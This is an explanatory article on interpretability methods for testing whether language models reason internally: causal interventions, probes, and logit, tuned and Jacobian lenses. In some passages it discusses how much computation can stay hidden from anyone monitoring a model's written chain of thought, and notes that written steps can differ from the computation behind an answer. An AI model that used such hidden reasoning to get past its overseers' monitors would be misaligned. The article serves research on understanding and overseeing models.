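# How interpretability can test whether AI models reason

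## What counts as reasoning inside a network

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what a neural network computes between its input and its output. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, contain billions of numerical settings learned from text, and no programmer wrote the procedure they use to answer a question. A model may reach a right answer by working through steps, by recalling it from memory, or by using a superficial cue that happens to lead to the same answer. Interpretability researchers try to find out which by reading the network's internal numbers, changing some of them, and observing the effect on the answer. The result matters to anyone who relies on a model for problems whose answers nobody knows yet, or who hopes to monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out.

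### How a transformer arrives at the next word

Almost every current language model is a transformer, which processes text as a sequence of tokens. A token is a whole word or part of one. Millière and Buckner's *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* gives the example of "camembert", which might split into "cam", "emb" and "ert". The network first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that is usually thousands long. All later steps revise those vectors.

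The revision happens in layers, which always run in the same order. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, has 28 layers, and the larger Qwen-2.5-32B has 64. At each token position, the layers share one vector, called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes it as a memory that every layer reads from and writes to. In the earliest layers it holds little more than the identity of the token, and later layers add to it. A network's activations at a given layer and position are the numbers it computes there for a given input.

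One part of each layer, attention, carries information between positions. For every token it computes three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position i with the key at each position j up to i by taking their dot product (multiply entry by entry, then add up). It divides the results by √d, where d is the number of entries in each key vector, and applies the softmax function, which converts them into positive weights that sum to one. The weight is therefore a_ij = softmax(q_i · k_j / √d), and position i receives the weighted sum of the values, Σ a_ij v_j. In the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", attention can carry information from "legs" to the vector at "is", seven words later. The other part of the layer, a feed-forward network, transforms the vector at each position separately.

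After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A forward pass is one run from the input to those scores. To produce longer text, software picks a token according to the scores, appends it to the input and runs the network again. A chain of thought is text a model writes this way to set out steps before its answer. Every later pass takes that text as part of its input.

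### Why one pass holds only so many steps

A forward pass can do a vast number of computations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence. Eight numbers can be added in three rounds, with four additions in the first, two in the second and one in the third, if the additions in each round happen at the same time. Parallel computation doesn't shorten the spider question in this way, because the animal has to be identified before its legs can be looked up. Within a pass, information moves up to later layers and across to later positions, but never back to earlier layers. If the layers that could supply a spider's leg count come before the layers that work out "spider", they can't use that result in the same pass. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) points out that in a standard transformer, a result from a late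 layer can get back to an early one only through the chain of thought.

Their measure of the limit borrows from complexity theory. Break the network's computation into simple operations, run in parallel whatever can run in parallel, and count the longest sequence that remains between one piece of readable text and the next. They calculate upper bounds of 4,490 operations for the smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter one. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use a slightly different count and give an approximation for standard transformers:

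depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the length of the residual stream vector and S is the number of tokens in the input, with the logarithms rounded up. A model with 60 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and an input of 131,072 tokens gives 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling the length of the vectors adds only 240, while doubling the number of layers doubles the total. These figures are upper limits in units of elementary arithmetic, which cannot be converted into steps of inference as a person would describe them.

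Experiments with the chain of thought switched off show the limit in practice. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) gave three older open models the same questions twice, once with room to write out steps and once with a cap on the answer, usually 32 tokens. On GSM8K, school word problems that take two to eight steps, the models scored between 14% and 40% when they had to answer directly and between 74% and 94% when they could write out steps. On MMLU, which mostly tests stored knowledge across 57 subjects, writing out steps added less than five percentage points. Direct accuracy also fell steadily as problems needed more serial steps. A theorem guarantees failure on long enough chains of steps, but Kurtulush calculates that for these models it applies only to prompts longer than 10 to the power of 10³⁴ tokens, so the evidence for a practical limit is the pattern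 in the scores. That evidence is weaker than it looks if the models had seen some of the knowledge questions in training, which they may have.

The phrase "fixed number of layers" now needs a qualification, because a looped transformer runs a block of layers several times before it outputs a token. Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...* that OpenAI built part of its Astra model this way. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as putting the depth of Astra's computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The depth is therefore still limited, but a model can do a lot within that limit. In Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026), the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt says Astra looks able to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head".

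### Recall, shortcuts and computed steps

A model that completes the spider prompt with "8" may simply have recalled the answer. If its training text contained the completed sentence or a close paraphrase, the network could map the prompt to "8" without an intermediate step, much as it maps "the capital of France is" to "Paris".

The network may instead have taken a shortcut, a route to the right answer that skips the steps the question calls for. In text about animals, "8" often appears near "legs" and "webs", and a network could raise the score of "8" from that association without representing any animal. Such a network would probably also answer 8 when asked for the number of legs on the bird that eats the animal that spins webs.

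The remaining possibility is that the network forms "spider" partway through its layers and later layers use it to get the leg count. "Spider" would then be an unspoken intermediate, a value that is needed to reach the answer but appears in neither the prompt nor the output. A two-hop question is one whose answer requires two facts joined by such a value. Both facts come from memory, but the process differs from recall alone because the second retrieval uses the result of the first as its input. According to Neuronpedia, a site with interactive interpretability tools, the open model Qwen answers the spider question correctly without writing any reasoning first, so if Qwen forms "spider", it does so inside the network.

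A definition of reasoning should distinguish these routes without requiring a network to think the way people do. One workable definition is that a model reasons on a task to the extent that it computes the intermediate results the task requires, its answer depends on them, and the same procedure works on new cases.

The definition includes dependence because a network can contain information it doesn't use. Millière and Buckner compare this to block letters thrown into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments could work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. They write that, under mainstream philosophical theories of representation, an activation pattern must carry information about a feature, influence behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and be capable of misrepresenting the feature. By that standard, a network that mistook the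 web-spinner for an ant should answer that it has 6 legs. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant" inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, the answer changed to 6.

The definition includes new cases because a network could form and use the intermediate "spider" and still have only a method that works for spiders. The phrase "to the extent that" allows for degrees, since a model might join facts reliably about animals and unreliably about composers. The definition doesn't address consciousness or understanding. It also doesn't specify where the intermediates are, because a model can hold them in its activations or write them into a chain of thought. The word "needed" is awkward because the intermediates can depend on the method. The spider question has one obvious intermediate, but there are several good ways to multiply 17 by 24, so a researcher has to propose one before looking for its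 steps.

### Why the answers alone do not settle it

All three routes end in "8". The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished between what a system computes, the representations and algorithm it uses, and the physical or software medium that carries them out. Counting right answers gives evidence about the first, whereas a question about reasoning concerns the second. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) liken most research on neural networks to behaviourism, the school of psychology that tried to explain people through stimulus and response. Behaviourism lost ground in the 1960s because it could not account for things like language learning and working memory. Davies and Khakzar still want to keep behavioural study, which in their view complements the study of mechanisms.

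The problem is worse for language models because they can memorise so much. Their training sets run to trillions of tokens and may well include the test questions. Networks can also memorise random labels for millions of data points, where there is no rule to learn. Millière and Buckner therefore treat memorisation as a null hypothesis, the explanation to assume until evidence rules it out.

For some achievements the evidence rules out recall, at least in its plain form. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Alpöge found the proof working with Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step,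 and that independent mathematicians verified it with several checkers. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to another famous problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. No training text contained these proofs, so no model could have recalled them.

Yet a valid proof does not show how it was produced. Lean checks that each line follows from earlier ones, so a system that drafted many candidates and kept those Lean accepted would pass the same check. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge published no explanation in ordinary language. Such an explanation would help mathematicians, but it would not show how Claude found the proof, because the steps a model writes down can differ from the computation behind its answer. A proof of that length also takes an enormous number of forward passes, so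 the finished proof does not show how much any single pass contributes.

### Three views of the question

Millière and Buckner think experiments inside the network can answer this question. They use the definition of cause from interventionism in the philosophy of science, on which X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or its probability, with all other variables held fixed. Under this definition, researchers can test whether the model uses "spider" when it answers the spider prompt. Millière and Buckner say that dismissing the question because a language model only predicts the next token, or only multiplies matrices, commits what they call the re-description fallacy. Those descriptions are true of the network whichever route it takes, so they cannot show which route it took.

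Millière and Buckner argue against the sceptical view that apparent reasoning is pattern matching over a huge store of text. They grant that many of GPT-4's feats could in principle have come from inflexible retrieval. They have argued elsewhere that memorisation cannot account for everything such models do, but they admit that they did not explain what the models do instead, and a sceptic may fairly ask for that explanation. The proofs of 2026 refute the claim that models only repeat stored answers, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that models recombine familiar fragments in ways that work until a problem differs too much from the training text.

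Much then depends on what "pattern matching" excludes. If forming "spider" and feeding it to a second lookup counts as pattern matching, the sceptic and the interventionist agree about what the network does and disagree only about what to call it. Otherwise, the sceptic is predicting that the network does not work this way, and a researcher can test that by changing the intermediate. The sceptic has a stronger argument in asking for evidence that the procedure carries over to new cases, since one successful intervention on one prompt provides little.

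Others doubt that there is a single thing to look for. Hoveyda, Kareem and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Diverse Reasoning Procedures in Foundation Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that neuroscience, philosophy and AI have no agreed account of what reasoning is or what kinds it has. They list eight kinds, acknowledging that the list is incomplete and the kinds overlap: deductive, causal, compositional, abductive (inferring the best explanation from incomplete information), mathematical, analogical and inductive, spatial, and meta-reasoning, which includes noticing gaps in one's own knowledge. They hypothesise that different kinds run on specialised and possibly separate pathways in the network. Interventions could confirm or refute this, so their position is compatible with Millière and Buckner's. If they are right, the common inference from one kind of reasoning to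 another fails. Their scheme classes multi-hop questions as deduction, so a clean result on the spider prompt would not show how the same model handles geometry. This is also why the working definition refers to reasoning "on a task".

### Two senses of "causal"

Hoveyda and colleagues use "causal reasoning" to mean the capacity to establish relationships of cause and effect between things. Millière and Buckner use "causal intervention" to mean a method in which researchers change an activation in a network to see whether the output changes. A researcher can use causal intervention to study how a model answers the spider question, even though the question has nothing to do with causes. An examiner can also test causal reasoning without any causal method, by asking a model whether a drug or the patient's age explains a recovery and marking only the answers. Some studies use causal intervention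 to test causal reasoning, for instance by altering the activation that represents the drug and checking whether the model's answer about the recovery changes. In such a study, "the causal effect" could mean the effect of the drug on the patient or the effect of the activation on the answer.

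## Stating a hypothesis that can fail

The claim "the model reasons about arithmetic" is hard to refute. Right answers fit it, and so do wrong ones, because people who reason also make mistakes. To test it, a researcher has to specify which intermediate values the network computes, in what order, and how each one affects the answer. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, warn against "just-so" stories, accounts of a network that are disconnected from what happens inside it. They write the account as a high-level causal model, a small set of variables and rules that describes how the network would compute its answer if the hypothesis were true. The rules of a causal model specify which values in the computation determine which others.

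### Variables, rules and interventions

A causal model in this sense consists of variables, a range of values for each, and a rule for each variable that fixes its value from the values of others. The inputs depend on nothing else in the model, nothing else depends on the output, and the intermediate variables lie in between. Take the prompt "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which Claude Opus 4.5 answers correctly in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The inputs are the four numbers, a, b, c and d. If the network works outwards from the brackets, the model is:

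P = a + b

Q = P × c

answer = Q + d

For this prompt P is 21, Q is 42 and the answer is 49.

An intervention replaces one of these rules with a constant and leaves the others alone. Setting P to 13 removes the rule P = a + b, so the 4 and the 17 no longer affect the answer. Q becomes 13 × 2 = 26 and the answer becomes 33. We can work this out before looking inside the network. If the network holds the sum of the bracket somewhere and uses it, putting a 13 in that place should make it answer 33.

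Nobody knows in advance which pattern of activations represents 13, so researchers run the network on a second input whose bracket adds up to 13 and copy the activations from that run into the first. This swap is called an interchange intervention. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with a network that adds three digits, on the hypothesis that it adds the first two and then the third. Given 1, 2 and 3, the network should answer 6. With the partial sum from 4, 5 and 6 copied in, it should answer 9 + 3 = 12. The hypothesis holds exactly only if the network gives the answer the hypothesis predicts for every such pair of inputs. There are 1,000 possible inputs and so a million ordered pairs, few enough for a computer to test them all. In the bracket problem, four numbers from 1 to 99 give about 96 million expressions even before pairing,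 so a researcher has to test a sample.

### What the rival hypotheses predict

Suppose the second input, the source, is (3 + 10) × 5 + 1. Its bracket sum is 13, its product is 65, and its answer is 66. If the bracket sum is copied into the original problem, the predicted answer is 13 × 2 + 7 = 33. If the product is copied instead, the predicted answer is 65 + 7 = 72.

But working outwards from the brackets is only one correct way to get 49. A network could instead multiply out the bracket, computing 4 × 2 = 8 and 17 × 2 = 34, adding these to get 42, and then adding 7, without ever computing 21. Or it could have stored the whole expression with its answer, in which case it would have no intermediate values.

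| Value replaced | Brackets first | Multiplying out | Recall of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 by 13 | 33 | no such value | no such value |
| 42 by 65 | 72 | 72 | no such value |
| 8 by 15 | no such value | 56 | no such value |

A researcher who tried only the swap of 42 for 65 and got 72 would have good evidence against recall but no evidence about how the network reached 42. The swap of 21 for 13 distinguishes between the two procedures. "No such value" is also a prediction, though it is harder to check. It means that copying from the source should not reliably give 33 anywhere in the network. An answer of 66 after a swap probably means that the swap copied the source's finished answer instead of a step towards it, and an answer of 49 means that the swap did not affect the answer. The source expression is a good choice because each of these outcomes is a different number.

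An answer of 33 still doesn't show that the network computed the sum. Early in the network, the activations hold the 4 and the 17 separately, before anything has added them. If a researcher copies both the 3 and the 10 from the source at that stage, any network that can do the problem will answer 33, even one that recalls whole expressions, because it is now in effect solving a different problem. To rule this out, the researcher also tries copying the 3 by itself. Some such copy should give (3 + 17) × 2 + 7 = 47 while the two numbers are separate, but none should once the network has replaced them with their sum.

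Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ran into an extreme form of this problem in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*. They trained GPT-2 small, an old 12-layer language model, to add any three numbers X, Y and Z from 1 to 10, and wrote out seven rival causal models. Three had one number as the intermediate variable, three had the sum of a pair, and one had the full sum, which the output copied. The full-sum causal model fitted perfectly at every layer, including the earliest ones, where the network had not yet added anything. It could hardly have failed, because the swap covered enough of the activations to carry everything the answer depended on, and a swap of that size produces the source's answer whatever the algorithm is. Pîslar and colleagues call this model trivial for that reason.

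The models with a single number as the intermediate variable fitted up to layer 4, and by layer 11 only the trivial model still fitted. In between, the pair X + Y fitted better than Y + Z or X + Z, probably because the network processes the input from left to right, so it can use X but not Z at Y. No pair fitted completely, however. Pîslar and colleagues conclude that the network represents different quantities for different inputs, and they describe a trade-off between a hypothesis's strength, measured by how many inputs it covers, and its accuracy on those inputs. A researcher can therefore rescue a failing hypothesis by narrowing it. "The network adds X and Y first when X is small" is a legitimate claim, but if the researcher chose the restriction after seeing which swaps worked, the claim needs a test on fresh inputs.

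### Choosing inputs that tell the hypotheses apart

Some inputs cannot test a hypothesis. In (4 + 17) × 0 + 7, the answer is 7 whatever the bracket adds up to, so the hypothesis predicts 7 after the bracket sum is swapped, and a network that ignores the swap also answers 7. If the test includes many input pairs like this, a false hypothesis will score well. This is more likely on tasks with few possible answers. Geiger, Lu and colleagues worked on a task with three, in which a network classifies the first of two sentences as implying the second, contradicting it, or doing neither. Many swaps on that task will leave the predicted answer unchanged. It is safest to score only pairs whose predicted answer differs from the original one.

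Pairs that differ in a single number help to locate a variable. If the source is (9 + 17) × 2 + 7, every difference between the two runs comes from the 9, and a researcher can follow its effects through the layers. But the source's answer is 59, and swapping in either its bracket sum or its product should also give 59, so the pair shows where something changed but not what. To identify what changed, the researcher needs a source like (3 + 10) × 5 + 1, which differs in every position. Another kind of pair keeps the variable fixed and changes its parts. The bracket in (6 + 15) × 5 + 1 also adds up to 21, so copying its sum should leave the answer at 49. If the network answers 53, the swap has carried over the 6 and left the 17 in place. This pair works as a control but should not count towards the score, because a swap that does nothing would also pass.

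Researchers test a model on combinations left out of its training to rule out the possibility that it is recalling memorised answers. Three numbers from 1 to 10 make only 1,000 problems, few enough for a small network to memorise, so perfect accuracy on all of them is weak evidence of reasoning. The sentence task in Geiger, Lu and colleagues' study is a better test. In its hardest version, the training set is provably the smallest from which a simple rule-based program could work out every test answer. An LSTM, an older kind of network, scored 99% on the training examples and 46% on the test examples. BERT, a transformer, scored almost 100% and 88%. Only BERT's result gives researchers a reason to look for a general procedure inside the network.

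To test whether a model can combine facts, some entities should be held out from linking two facts during training. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) describes experiments in which transformers learned single facts about many entities but saw only some of those entities as the link in a two-hop sentence. A question linked by one of the other entities tests whether the network has learned to combine facts in general or only through entities it has seen as links.

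In practice, the first check is whether the model can do the task. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small open models on 20 two-hop chains, such as *The Lion King* to Simba to Scar. Each model answered nearly every single-hop question but only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined questions. The typical mistake was to stop halfway, giving "Denmark" as the capital of Hamlet's country. The researchers kept 10 or 11 chains per model for the internal analysis, which is right because a swap cannot reveal a procedure that the model does not have. The findings therefore apply only to the chains that each model could already answer, about half of the total.

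### Shortcuts in two-hop questions

Passing the competence check is not enough. Another of the 20 chains runs from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris. A model could get from the Eiffel Tower to Paris without using France, because the two names must occur together in millions of documents. The chain from the *Mona Lisa* through Leonardo to Italy has the same weakness.

A model can also answer correctly using only part of the question. Suppose it is asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The intended reasoning is that she was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted the Games that year. But a model that ignored the actress and the year might still say "the United States", because that country has hosted the Summer Games more often than any other. A model might also give that answer because Johansson is American.

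Yang and colleagues built a data set called SOCRATES to exclude both shortcuts. They searched large public collections of training text and dropped questions whose first term and answer appeared together. For each model, they also excluded questions it still answered correctly with part of the question missing, since it was probably guessing. They counted a model's failures only where it could supply both single facts, so that a missing fact would not look like an inability to combine facts. SOCRATES has 7,232 questions, with four kinds of unstated intermediate. The best models they tested joined the two facts about 80% of the time when the intermediate was a country and about 5% when it was a year. An average over the whole set would have hidden that gap. The search can miss terms that occur together in text outside those collections, and the companies behind the strongest models do not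 publish their training data.

Later models have done better on other questions, though the scores are not comparable with those on SOCRATES. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) used numbers to link unrelated facts, with questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon, and few texts are likely to mention the two together. Each template had so many possible answers that always giving the most likely one would score under 5%. Greenblatt also avoided descriptions like "17th US president", which a model may treat as another name for Andrew Johnson. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any steps. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. For Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, the question was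 followed by the numbers 1 to 300, which gave them more positions to compute in but no extra information. Without these numbers, they scored 17% and 46%. Gemini's reasoning mode cannot be switched off, so Greenblatt had to work around it, and estimates a little under a 10% chance that this seriously inflated its score.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra goes further. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, wrote 24 new prompts and ran each at least 20 times on Astra and on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, again with no written steps. One prompt requires the model to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the surname and name the element with that atomic number. Astra always got it right, and Sol did so 30% of the time. When the prompt described Belgrade only as the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube, Astra's score fell to 70% and Sol's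 to zero. When the prompt also replaced the Danube's name with a description based on Einstein's birthplace, Astra scored 20%. Because the prompts were new, the models could not have memorised the questions with their answers, but they could still have guessed. Most surnames have between four and ten letters, so a model that went straight to a light element would sometimes be right. The 20% is therefore weak evidence, but luck is a much less likely explanation for the 100% on the Belgrade prompt.

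Researchers can also train a model on invented facts, which no earlier document could have linked. Balesni and colleagues (2024) did this with models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. The models failed to join two invented facts but could join an invented fact to a real one. Success in such a test is strong evidence of reasoning. Failure is harder to interpret, because a model may store a fact learned in brief extra training differently from one it has met in thousands of documents.

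A simpler solution is to put the facts in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, then asked for a birth year that required combining two of these facts. Guessing among the three years gives 33.3%, and even models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did not reliably do better. A score of 35% would be close to chance on this test but far above chance on Greenblatt's questions.

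### Deciding the result in advance

A researcher who looks for an intermediate value in enough parts of a network will eventually seem to find it, even if it isn't there. With 60 layers and 12 token positions, there are 720 places to try. If each trial has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 36 will look successful when the hypothesis is false everywhere. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-imaging study that detected apparent activity in a dead fish because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper mainly argues that, although such a correction would help with false alarms, it would not help with the deeper problem that a record of a network's computation fits more than one explanation. Pîslar and colleagues make the related point that infinitely many algorithms solve any task, since one can always add useless steps.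 Testing can therefore show only that a hypothesis does better than the alternatives someone has thought of.

Psychology responded to its own run of false positives partly by having researchers register their predictions before collecting data. Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* proposes the same for claims about mechanisms. Researchers would record a prediction before the test data exist, then test it on networks they have not yet examined. A modest version for the bracket problem would go as follows.

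1. Write down the rivals as causal models: brackets first, multiplying out, and recall. Leave out any model, like the full sum in the GPT-2 experiment, that would fit whatever the network did.
2. Check that the network can solve problems of this kind, and draw pairs of problems for which the rivals predict different answers. Use half of the pairs to search for the place that holds the bracket sum and keep the other half unseen.
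3. For each unseen pair, record the answer that each rival predicts, along with the original answer and the source's answer. For the pair above, the entry for the bracket sum would read 33 for brackets first, 49 for no effect and 66 for a copied answer.
4. Fix the threshold before running the unseen pairs. One might count the brackets-first hypothesis as supported if at least 80% of the swaps give the predicted answer, and as refuted below 20%. Merely beating chance is too low a bar, because a hypothesis about how the network solves these problems in general predicts success on nearly all of them. A score of 50% would suggest that the network works this way on some problems, and the researcher would need a new hypothesis about which ones, and new pairs to test it on.

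## Reading intermediate steps from activations

To swap the bracket sum in (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 for another value, a researcher first has to find it in the model's activations. The residual stream consists of unlabeled numbers, which also encode the current word, its grammar and much else. Methods for reading the stream differ in how much the researcher must specify in advance. Probes require the most, because the researcher has to name the variable and supply its true values.

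### Probes

To train a probe for the bracket sum, a researcher runs the network on a few thousand problems. For each problem i, they record the activation h_i at one layer and position, along with the correct sum P_i. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds a constant. Training picks the weights w and the constant b that minimise the total squared error,

Σ (P_i − w · h_i − b)²

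while the network itself stays fixed. If the variable has categories, such as which animal a prompt describes, the probe gives each category a probability, and training raises the probability of the correct one. The researcher then scores the probe on problems it was not trained on. The usual score for a numerical variable is R², the share of the variation in P that the predictions account for. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average every time.

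All this requires little more than an ordinary regression. But each probe covers only one variable at one place in the network, so a researcher who trains probes only for the bracket sum will not find out whether the network multiplies out the bracket instead.

A probe can also do the computation it is meant to detect. If one set of weights reads out the 4 and another reads out the 17, adding the two sets gives a linear probe that outputs 21, even at an early layer where the network has not yet added the two numbers.

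More flexible probes can memorise as well. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe memorises, and tested it on probes for parts of speech in ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random label, so that "cat" might always be 7 and "run" always 12, and trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels. ELMo could not have learned the random labels, so a high score on them had to come from the probe memorising them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A probe with 97% on the real task and 92% on the control has a selectivity of 5 points, and is weaker evidence that the model represents parts of speech than a probe with 95% and 60%. In their experiments, probes on ELMo's first layer were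 slightly more accurate than probes on its second, but those on the second were much more selective.

A control task wouldn't reveal that the probe is adding 4 and 17 itself. If each pair of numbers had a random label in place of its sum, a linear probe would do badly, so its selectivity would look excellent. A better check here is to predict the sum from the raw inputs. A regression on the two numbers gives an R² of 1, so a probe's success in reading their sum wouldn't be evidence that the network had computed it.

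*Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* (Hou et al., 2023) introduced MechanisticProbe, a method for recovering a whole reasoning tree, which is a diagram of which pieces of the input combine to give which conclusions. One task was to find a number by its rank in a list, such as the third-smallest. The steps in the tree for that example are to pick out the three smallest numbers and then take the largest of them. Using the model's attention weights, one simple classifier predicted which inputs belonged to the tree, and another predicted their height in it. The method recovered the tree for most examples, in GPT-2 on the list task and in LLaMA on simple problems in English. Hou and colleagues took this as evidence of multi-step reasoning. However, attention weights don't show what information a model takes from the positions it draws on,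 or whether its answer depends on that information.

A more recent criticism is that probes respond to particular words. In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on the changes in activations from one layer to the next instead of the activations themselves. This largely removes whatever stays constant through the layers, such as the identity of a word. The classifier generalized to new data sets better than ordinary probes did, and was better at distinguishing quoted insults from intended ones. But it only classifies answers as right or wrong and doesn't show the steps behind them. Like any probe, it also needs labelled answers.

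### Lenses

A lens replaces the researcher's chosen variable with the model's own vocabulary. It turns an activation in a middle layer into a ranked list of words, and nobody has to guess beforehand which words will appear. The simplest version, the logit lens, treats the activation as if the network had already finished. If h is the activation and W is the unembedding matrix, which scores the tokens after the last layer, the readout is

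softmax(W norm(h))

where norm is the rescaling that the model applies before that last step. There is nothing to train. The method assumes that the middle layers use the same directions for the same words as the last layer does. That assumption is reasonable near the end, because each layer only adds to the residual stream, and it gets worse further back. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues applied several lenses to a question with Mars as its unspoken intermediate and "red" as its answer. In the upper layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the logit lens gave "Mars" and then "red". Below about 58% of the model's depth, it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

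The tuned lens tries to correct for the change of directions by fitting a matrix A and a constant vector b for each layer ℓ:

softmax(W norm(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ))

Training adjusts A and b until this readout matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. On the Mars question, the top word was "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards. "Mars" appeared in the list in some layers, but ranked below predictions of the output.

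Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, explains why in his contribution to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. A regression between layers gives the best guess of the final layer from the current one. If an activation contains "spider" and the prompt is a question about legs, the best guess is "8", even if the network has not yet retrieved the leg count. The regression therefore includes computation that later layers have yet to do, which can hide the step a researcher wants to see. In the early layers, the tuned lens barely uses the activation. Gurnee and colleagues found that its advantage over the logit lens there came entirely from b, which is the same for every input.

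The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026, starts from a different question: if this activation changed by a tiny amount, how would the model's later output change? For a tiny change the relationship is linear, and a matrix called the Jacobian describes it. The entry in row i and column j gives the change in the i-th number of the final vector per unit of change in the j-th number of h. The J-lens averages these matrices over many prompts, over every position t at which the change could occur, and over every position t′ from t onwards at which it could have an effect:

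J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The readout then applies this one matrix in place of all the remaining layers:

softmax(W norm(J_ℓ h))

Averaging separates a concept's general effect on what the model says from its effect in one prompt. In the spider prompt, pushing the activation towards "spider" raises the score of "8", because the prompt is about the number of legs. In a prompt about what the animal eats, the same push might raise "flies". Across a thousand unrelated texts, these prompt-specific effects mostly average out, but a tendency to say "spider" at some later point recurs. Each token therefore has a direction at each layer, called a J-lens vector. The vector is v = J_ℓᵀu, where u is the token's row of W, adjusted for the rescaling step. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that a small step along v raises that token's score faster, on average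 over contexts, than an equal step in any other direction. J-lens vectors can therefore be used to change activations as well as to read them. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, the logit and tuned lenses mostly lack that second use.

Most of the computation comes at the start. Calculating the Jacobian takes one backward pass, which traces effects from the output back through the layers, for each number in the residual stream vector on each prompt. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts, which takes about four million backward passes if the vectors have 4,096 numbers. But ten prompts were enough to beat the other lenses, and Nanda reports that four prompts on a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters took about an hour on eight high-end processors. Once the Jacobian is calculated, each reading takes one matrix multiplication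 per layer.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with known unspoken intermediates, including two-hop questions, arithmetic and rhyming couplets. The J-lens ranked the intermediate near the top more reliably than the other lenses on all six sets, though it only slightly outperformed the logit lens on the two-hop questions. The tuned lens found almost nothing on the couplets, yet it was the best at predicting the model's next word at every depth, and the J-lens was generally the worst. A lens that predicts the output well can therefore be a poor guide to the steps before it. Every intermediate in the comparison was a single token, which suits the J-lens. Nanda's group repeated the tests on Qwen 3.6 27B, using new prompts and averaging over twenty-five texts. They reproduced the results for multilingual prompts and misspellings but not for poetry or arithmetic.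 Nanda thinks the group's own mistakes or the weaker model could explain this.

Because the J-lens can only output single tokens, it shows some concepts only as fragments. On a question whose intermediate step was photosynthesis, its closest readout was "phot", and it showed blackmail as "black". A researcher who already suspects photosynthesis can interpret the fragment, but one who doesn't may miss it. The concepts a lens can show also depend on the tokenizer. Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for whole Chinese phrases. In the readouts on ambiguous sentences, Nanda's group found several that mean roughly "what does this mean", which has no single token in an English vocabulary.

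Gurnee and colleagues tried to get around the restriction with a "template lens". For each of about 12,700 words, Claude wrote passages that led up to the word without using it. The researchers then derived a direction for the word by comparing the average activation at the end of those passages with the average for other words. On 126 multi-step questions, this lens found long words about as well as short ones, while the J-lens did much worse on the long ones. But like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the final answer instead of the intermediate step, and someone has to choose its word list in advance. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) instead derives a direction from the text of each candidate phrase and ranks the candidates against the activation. One of its checks is to swap in a different activation and see whether the ranking changes.

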